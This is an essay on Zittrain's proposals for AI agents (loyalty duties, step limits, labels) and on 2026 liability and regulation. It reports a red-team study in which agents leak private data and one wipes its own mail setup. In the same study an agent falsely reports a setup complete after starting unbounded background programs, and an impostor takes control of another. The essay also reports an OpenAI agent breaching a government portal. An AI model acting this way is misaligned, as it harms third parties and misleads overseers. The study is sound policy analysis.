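Zittrain was quoting those figures from memory, and the measured ones are slightly different. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) gives the two rules as 99.83% and 127%, so the prices rose about 26.8% a round. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011) reports that when Eisen's lab first looked, used copies started at $35.54 and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The other new copy would then have cost about $2.2 million, close to the price Zittrain remembered. After ten more rounds, it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011.

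The cheaper seller then noticed and cut its price to $106.23. The rival's program promptly set its price at $134.97, and five days later the price was back up to $237.19 because both pricing rules were still in place. Zittrain argues that each program was designed as if the other did not exist, and that nobody was responsible for how they interacted.

### A duty of loyalty

Zittrain proposes three remedies for different parts of this problem. He begins with the legal sense of "agent": someone who represents another person and must put that person's lawful interests first. A stockbroker who recommends a bad investment because it pays a commission has broken that duty. The maker of a free AI agent may have a similar reason to have it steer users toward whoever pays the maker, while it talks to them like a friend.

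Zittrain builds on the work of Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who developed the idea of information fiduciaries. These are companies with a legal duty to put the interests of the people whose data they hold before their own. For AI agents, the duty would fall on the company that offers the service. An AI travel agent under this duty could not favor a hotel in return for payment. Regulators could enforce the duty, or users could sue.

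The best-known objection predates AI agents. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019 that directors of a company such as Facebook could not also serve its users loyally, because they already owe a duty to its shareholders, who profit when the company exploits users' data. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would reduce the pressure on lawmakers to restrict targeted advertising or break up the largest firms. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute that protected users would settle the conflict in the users' favor. He also saw the duty to users as an addition to competition law rather than a replacement for it.

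Balkin has the stronger legal argument, but it depends on a legislature passing a strict statute, and Khan and Pozen had good reason to doubt that one would. Their worry about business models also applies to agents. Desai and Riedl cite a figure from April 2026 that only 2% of households pay for generative AI, so most people will be using services that have to make money in another way. Users would also find disloyalty hard to prove, because the hotel recommendation looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it. This is the problem with intellectual debt generally.

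Other lawyers object to the comparison with human agents. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, regards agentic AI as a tool of its developer and user and "not the common law agent of either". Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes DeMott's view as a correction to scholars who assume software must be a legal agent because its makers call it one. The objection weakens Zittrain's proposal less than it seems to, because a legislature can impose a duty of loyalty on the company without deciding that the software is anybody's agent.

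Deven Desai, a law professor at Georgia Tech, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask what software engineers can do about each. They rely largely on APIs, the interfaces between programs. A shop's API controls which orders the shop accepts, whatever an agent requests, and such controls already support more than $1 trillion a year of American online retail. For this reason, they think Zittrain's scenario of a thousand pizzas ordered by accident is unlikely. They also want developers to train models to avoid conflicts of interest, which they say computer science has neglected, and to have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

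Desai and Riedl also want loyalty, but they would leave it to developers' training methods, as "soft law" that governments do not directly enforce. The companies with the conflict of interest would then have to remove it themselves. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also starts from the relationship between agents and the people they serve, but as Desai and Riedl describe his proposals, he relies more on making agents visible and assigning liability.

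Better enforcement of an agent's loyalty to its user would not fully protect other people. The harassing bot is loyal to the person who paid for it. Zittrain's reference to "lawful" interests rules that case out, but agents can harm strangers in ways that no law forbids. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Agents and Trust* (2025), he asked what agents owe to the people they talk to and "what do they owe to society at large?"

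### A limit on steps

Zittrain also wants agents to stop after a set number of steps until a person revives them. The idea comes from the internet, where every packet of data carries a counter called time to live, or TTL. Each router that passes the packet on lowers the counter by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Without this, a packet sent into a misconfigured part of the network could circle forever. Some kinds of agent could be allowed more steps than others, and the limit would be visible, so that anyone who came across an agent with a million steps could wonder what it was doing.

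For example, if both Amazon sellers' programs had stopped after ten rounds, the price of Zittrain's $20 book would have reached about $249, and a person would have had to look at it before it rose further. But every honest seller would also have to approve its program's work every ten rounds.

TTL works because packets must pass through routers to cross the internet, and router owners benefit from discarding lost packets. Agents have no equivalent yet. A company that runs a model on its own computers could count an agent's steps, but it often charges by the amount of text the model processes, so it earns more the longer the agent runs. A website's operator can count only the agent's visits to that site. If the agent's owner runs a downloadable model at home, nobody else can count the steps.

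A step is also hard to define. Forwarding a packet is always the same small act, while an agent might read a page or delete a database in one step. An agent near its limit could start a second program with a fresh allowance of steps, unless the new program inherited the agent's count.

### License plates

Zittrain's last proposal is to label the data that agents send and receive. The label would show that an agent was involved and provide a way to reach the person or process behind it. He compares it to a license plate, which lets another driver report a car without learning who owns it, though the authorities can identify the owner if they need to.

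Zittrain would encourage labels for AI agents, rather than require them, by capping the liability of companies whose agents carry one. Since most people will get their agents from a few large platforms, labeling by those platforms could cover much of the market. Businesses would push other companies to adopt labels by distrusting unlabeled agents. For example, a pizzeria that received an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabeled agent could ask who was behind it.

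A malicious operator can leave the label off and have the agent pose as a person. The pizzeria then has reason to suspect every unlabeled customer. Most of them are human and may have to prove it, which would take away some of the anonymity that the license plate was meant to protect. Capping a company's losses also gives it less reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than the cap. Zittrain does not say how high the cap should be.

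Labels must also refer to something stable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law has to identify and distinguish agents before it can hold anyone accountable for them, which is difficult when software can copy itself. A plate that can be traced to a person avoids part of this problem. It would also fit an August 2026 ruling by a US appeals court, reported by Techdirt, that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt says the hard part is working out which person that is.

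### What people have built since

Engineers have moved quickly to connect agents to other software. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use outside tools. By February 2026 it had more than 70,000 potential servers, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of machines.

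Identification has come more slowly. The US standards agency, NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 and has supported a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes a system for authorizing access that is being developed for the Model Context Protocol. Authorization, such as permission to open a file, is useful but narrower than Zittrain's label, which a stranger should be able to read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes ways to report incidents, undo an agent's actions and hold agents to commitments they make to one another.

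Bucknall and colleagues support Zittrain's case for acting early. Engineers later designed secure replacements for the internet's early protocols, which relied on trust, but each network gained little from switching until others did too, and the old protocols were already everywhere. They also point out that a few people and companies control the new protocols for AI agents, with less formal accountability than the internet's standards body has. Zittrain's remedies don't address this problem.

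Zittrain took these questions to two workshops at Harvard, which he organized with Joshua Joseph, the Berkman Klein Center's chief AI scientist, and others. In February 2026, according to the center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), participants discussed whether identification standards could come from industry, regulation or the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. Participants at the March workshop discussed how closely to tether agents to their creators and how anonymous a license plate should be, according to the center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026). The center reports that people left with concrete ideas, but it announced no standard.

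### The remedies against the evidence of 2026

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six AI agents the sort of freedom Zittrain had worried about. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to e-mail, chat, lasting memory and a computer's command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each had its own virtual machine and a human owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports eleven cases in which things went wrong and five in which the agents held out. The team was looking for weaknesses, so the results don't show how often agents fail.

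One researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and set up a recurring task to check for more messages. In another test, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no stopping point, then reported that the setup was complete. A time-to-live (TTL) limit is meant to stop this behavior, but its effect depends on what it measures. The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while a long programming job can use far more. A limit on steps that left room for useful work might therefore not have stopped the conversation, though a limit measured in days would have. The background programs would have needed their own limits.

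Failures of loyalty were more common. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 e-mails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole e-mail containing it. In a third case, an agent tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own e-mail setup, but the secret was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall everything.

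Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could not reliably identify whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. The researchers think part of this problem is built in, because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's e-mail as the same kind of text. A legal duty of loyalty might get the owner compensation and would give companies a reason to work on the problem, but it would not provide a solution.

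The same study shows that labels would have to identify people as well as agents. A researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent checked the account number behind the name and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files at his request and gave him administrative control. A license plate on the agent would not have prevented this, because the impostor was human.

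The agents were also less independent than one might expect from Zittrain's first dial. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone, and their scheduled tasks often failed to start. Much of the harm came from people giving them bad orders.

An incident in June 2026 came closer to what Zittrain feared. An OpenAI agent researching public healthcare costs got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the government and OpenAI agree that there is no evidence it reached personal records, but they had not settled whether it also wrote files to an internal server.

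The twelve-week delay before OpenAI reported the breach angered the government most. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account. The breach took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing old activity, and told the agency on 10 September in an e-mail to a public inbox.

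Labels would have helped most. OpenAI did not want to hide, and if its agent had identified itself, the portal's staff could have noticed the visits and contacted the company in June, provided that they kept and read their records. Avoiding the remaining weeks of delay would have required a duty to report incidents promptly, which is not among Zittrain's three remedies. A duty of loyalty to the user would not have protected a third party like the Australian government, and a step limit would have helped only if the agent had happened to reach it in time. The case also counts against Desai and Riedl's confidence in APIs, since the agent got in by exploiting the portal's public interface.

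A limit on the number of steps an agent can take would not prevent harm that takes only one step, such as sending a false tip about a crime to a police website. A label could let the police treat the tip with suspicion and trace it to whoever ran the agent, but only after the agent had sent it.

Requiring machines to get the user's confirmation before acting in the world might prevent such a tip. Zittrain mentioned this rule in passing in the Lawfare interview, but doubted that it would be enough, because people click "yes" to almost anything, such as an app that shows a dancing hamster. He also recalled the "air gap", an old way of protecting critical equipment by keeping it off the internet and having a person carry instructions to it. He thought it might no longer be the right method, but complained that developers were ignoring its lessons in the rush to connect models to the world.

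## Who should answer for AI: Zittrain's views in 2025 and 2026

A license plate can identify the company behind an AI agent, but somebody still has to decide what that company owes and who may set rules for it. Zittrain approached these questions with a framework he had developed for social media. *Three eras of digital governance* (Zittrain, 2019) describes three ways of thinking about internet regulation: rights, public health and process.

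### Rights, public health and process

In the rights era, most people who studied the internet feared censorship more than harmful speech, and wanted the companies that carried speech to interfere as little as possible. In 2004, for example, the first Google result for the word "Jew" was an antisemitic website. Google called the result offensive but declined to change it, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, backed the decision.

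The public health era began around 2010. Anti-vaccination videos spread from person to person, helped by platforms that promoted whatever held people's attention, and measles came back. Someone who thinks in terms of rights may say that freedom requires tolerating such material. A public health approach collects evidence of harms and benefits and looks for ways to reduce the harm, whoever started it.

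Zittrain finds something right in both approaches, and doubts that a vote or a court ruling can settle the conflict while people trust institutions so little. In 2019 he saw the process era as only beginning. Its aim is to decide in a way that even the losers can accept. One of his examples is Facebook's oversight board, an independent body whose rulings would bind the company. The Berkman Klein Center's *Answering impossible questions* (2020) quotes him and John Bowers arguing that the process era did not necessarily mean uprooting the laws of the rights era.

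### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Zittrain's students discovered that ChatGPT could not output his name. When a conversation led to the name, the chatbot stopped, sometimes mid-word, and returned an error saying it was unable to produce a response. He wrote about this in *The Atlantic* in December 2024, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025) reprints the essay. ChatGPT worked normally if a user added his middle initial, which suggested that a separate filter was checking the model's text after it was generated.

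OpenAI told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about those people. Zittrain had made no such request. Around 2023 the company had checked what the model produced about a few professors, and it blocked his name because of something it found. It also blocked the name of Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had written that ChatGPT falsely accused him of sexual harassment. It had added another name, David Mayer, by mistake.

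Zittrain was concerned about how companies steer their models without users noticing, not about the block itself. Companies give their models extra training to refuse some requests, and they write standing instructions, called system prompts, that users usually cannot see. He wants companies to disclose both, because they can contain "social and moral judgments". Someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 cannot tell whether the Chinese government has pressed the company to change the answer. But ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all gave Zittrain straightforward accounts of the massacre. He points to Lumen, a Berkman Klein database that records changes to Google Search after copyright complaints and some other legal demands.

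If two or three models end up answering everyone's questions, Zittrain wants a public process for deciding how to shape the answers, and an independent record of the choices. He says companies cannot adopt such rules on their own and expect people to accept them as legitimate. Facebook's board, which Facebook proposed, would struggle to meet that standard. He does not say who would run the process instead. He discloses that OpenAI supports a data project at the Harvard Law School Library, which he directs.

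### Liability for what a model writes

In an April 2026 interview with Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, Zittrain discussed who should pay for harm. He said that companies that write software do not bear the full cost of making it secure, and that governments normally step in to correct that kind of market failure. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model that its researchers said could exploit critical flaws across much of the internet. Zittrain thought such a model might lead governments to act.

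American law on liability for online speech, as opposed to code, starts from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed the act in the 1990s to keep indecent material away from children, and Section 230 survived when the Supreme Court struck down the act's core provisions in 1997. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook showed the post to millions of people. Zittrain now thinks that companies worth billions can afford to find and limit unlawful content, and that they should pay damages when they fail and people are hurt.

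Section 230 protects a company only for content that somebody else provides. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so Zittrain finds it hard to call the answer third-party content. He also thinks the companies have undercut that defense. When authors complain that companies trained models on their books, the companies reply that a model transforms the books into something new. That makes it awkward for them to argue in other cases that somebody else wrote the output.

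Some lawyers still think the law can stretch that far. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But users had written those posts. In two cases against Meta, the same federal court found that the protection might not apply to advertisements that AI had enhanced or revised. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that Section 230 might not cover AI output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared that year to distance AI companies from relying on it.

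Zittrain expects model makers to fall back on a practical argument that social media companies made earlier. If they had to answer for everything their models produce, they could not afford to run them, and society would lose something valuable. The argument is economically sound. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, each worth $1 to the person who asked, and the company earns five cents on each. Ten answers are wrong and cost people $20,000 each. Users gain $1 million and victims lose $200,000, so the service does more good than harm. But a company that earns $50,000 and owes $200,000 will close the service or make it refuse any question that could lead to a lawsuit.

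This is a good argument against liability for every error, but a poor one against liability for errors the company could have prevented cheaply. A $30,000 repair that prevented eight of the ten bad answers would have saved people $160,000. A company that never pays damages has little financial reason to make the repair, and Zittrain sees the same problem in insecure software.

American courts have so far relied largely on ordinary rules about fault. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. That gives companies a reason to make the $30,000 repair. The court also found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact. Zittrain had already rejected that reasoning in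 his essay on the blocked names, because people rely on chatbots despite the fine print. His example was the television commentator Ana Navarro-Cárdenas, who shared a list of relatives whom presidents had pardoned. ChatGPT had made up one of them, Woodrow Wilson's brother-in-law "Hunter deButts".

Google did less well in July 2026, when a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge recognized "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage, and Google may still win. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which also covers why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

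A court in Munich came closest to Zittrain's reasoning. Google's AI search summaries had confused two publishers with disreputable companies and tied them to scams, a connection found in none of the linked sources. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and barred Google from spreading the claims. The order is a temporary injunction under German law, so it does not bind American judges.

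Model makers have other defenses. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She also argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech.

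Even where Section 230 applies, companies may now get less from it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes an August decision in a case against Meta. The decision means that a company can no longer appeal immediately if a trial judge refuses it the protection, and may face a long lawsuit first. The argument about cost is strong here, because a small forum may be unable to afford a lawsuit that Meta can. OpenAI, meanwhile, faces more suits from eight state attorneys general, who sued it separately on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble ones that Meta had settled in August.

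### Government after April 2026

In the April interview Zittrain also compared AI with earlier technologies. The US government built the interstate highways and licensed broadcasters. With AI, as with the internet, it paid for some of the early science and private companies did the rest, so now "the government is just another customer". He said this may please people who distrust the state, especially on speech, but it makes it harder to see where the public interest comes in. He was surprised that there had not been more conflict.

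The government was already behaving unlike most customers, who go elsewhere when they dislike a seller's terms. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks or for mass surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred its AI from the department's contracts, and Anthropic sued.

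In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says that officials had reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the largest AI companies. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had released only a discussion draft of their Great American AI Act. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

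Zittrain's description of the government was therefore out of date within about two months. His worry about the public interest is still relevant, because The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A licensing process that outsiders cannot examine has the same fault as OpenAI's list of names.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Zittrain had written about the same ability in 2024, but he wanted companies to tell the public how they used it. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic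 asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Zittrain had also suggested that states might become less hands-off, and several have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. In July, Illinois passed what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

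These laws resemble what Zittrain favored in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center printed alongside the names essay. He wanted at least an inventory of what people are doing with AI, which regulation could "lightly require". He was also interested in "dynamic regulation", meaning rules that lawmakers write in advance and take effect only if a stated event occurs. He doubted that governments should control AI through the chips that train it. He thought that, if it worked, it would give them too much power to watch private computing. He expected it to fail, because other hardware could replace today's chips and people can do harm with existing models. The state laws avoid that problem, but their reporting and audit rules do not make developers pay for the harm their models cause.

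### Recursive self-improvement and ordinary product rules

Payment after the fact would be little use against the danger that AI companies themselves were warning about by the autumn of 2026. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. Zittrain's center had put such long-term risks second in 2017. He discussed them with the Harvard Gazette in October 2026, in an interview by Mulcahy (2026), in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*

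Zittrain explained the word "recursive" with a family tree. You find your ancestors by identifying your parents, then their parents, and so on. Similarly, people could ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask the new one to do the same. But somebody has to define "better". If each AI may refine the definition, the systems could be very different from the first after a few generations. Zittrain thinks this also shows how hard it would be to start the process. Anthropic's definition, which Mulcahy quotes, is an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It requires full autonomy but doesn't mention a chain of successors or require a successor to be better.

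Zittrain described two views of current models. Some people think the models mainly match patterns in earlier work and cannot make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires, unless faster computation and more memory are enough. Others think that even models with little imagination have plenty of human ideas to draw on, and could quickly build and test systems unlike themselves. On this view, one of those systems might learn by acting in the world and then design a better successor.

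People who agree that AI can improve AI may still disagree about whether that improvement has a limit. If the first generation gains 10 points and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total never passes 20, but if each gains at least as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Zittrain said that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something". Dynamic regulation would suit that uncertainty because a rule could take effect when a company hands the design of its next model entirely to AI, whatever the year. Regulators would still need a way to detect that.

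Alex Pascal, the center's executive director, worked on AI policy in the Biden administration. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, from August 2026, he asks why AI should be treated differently from other products. He wants lawmakers to decide what the technology should be for, then set incentives and ways to hold developers accountable. He says lawmakers need an understanding of people more than of the technical details. He takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks it gets disproportionate attention compared with AI in health care, finance and employment. He praises the states for experimenting in those areas.

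Zittrain's argument about insecure software fits this approach well. Pascal also shares Zittrain's complaint about the two phases of a new technology, a problem Pascal calls the "Collingridge dilemma". But product rules help less with the problem in the names essay. Inspectors can agree that a toaster that catches fire is defective, but they have no similar test for a chatbot's answer to a disputed political question.

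Pascal makes his own exception for truly autonomous agents, citing the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Techdirt objects to calling such agents "rogue", because they were using any means that worked to pursue the goals people had given them. On that view, the people who set the goals and limits can still be held responsible. That would be much harder after several generations of AI systems had designed one another.
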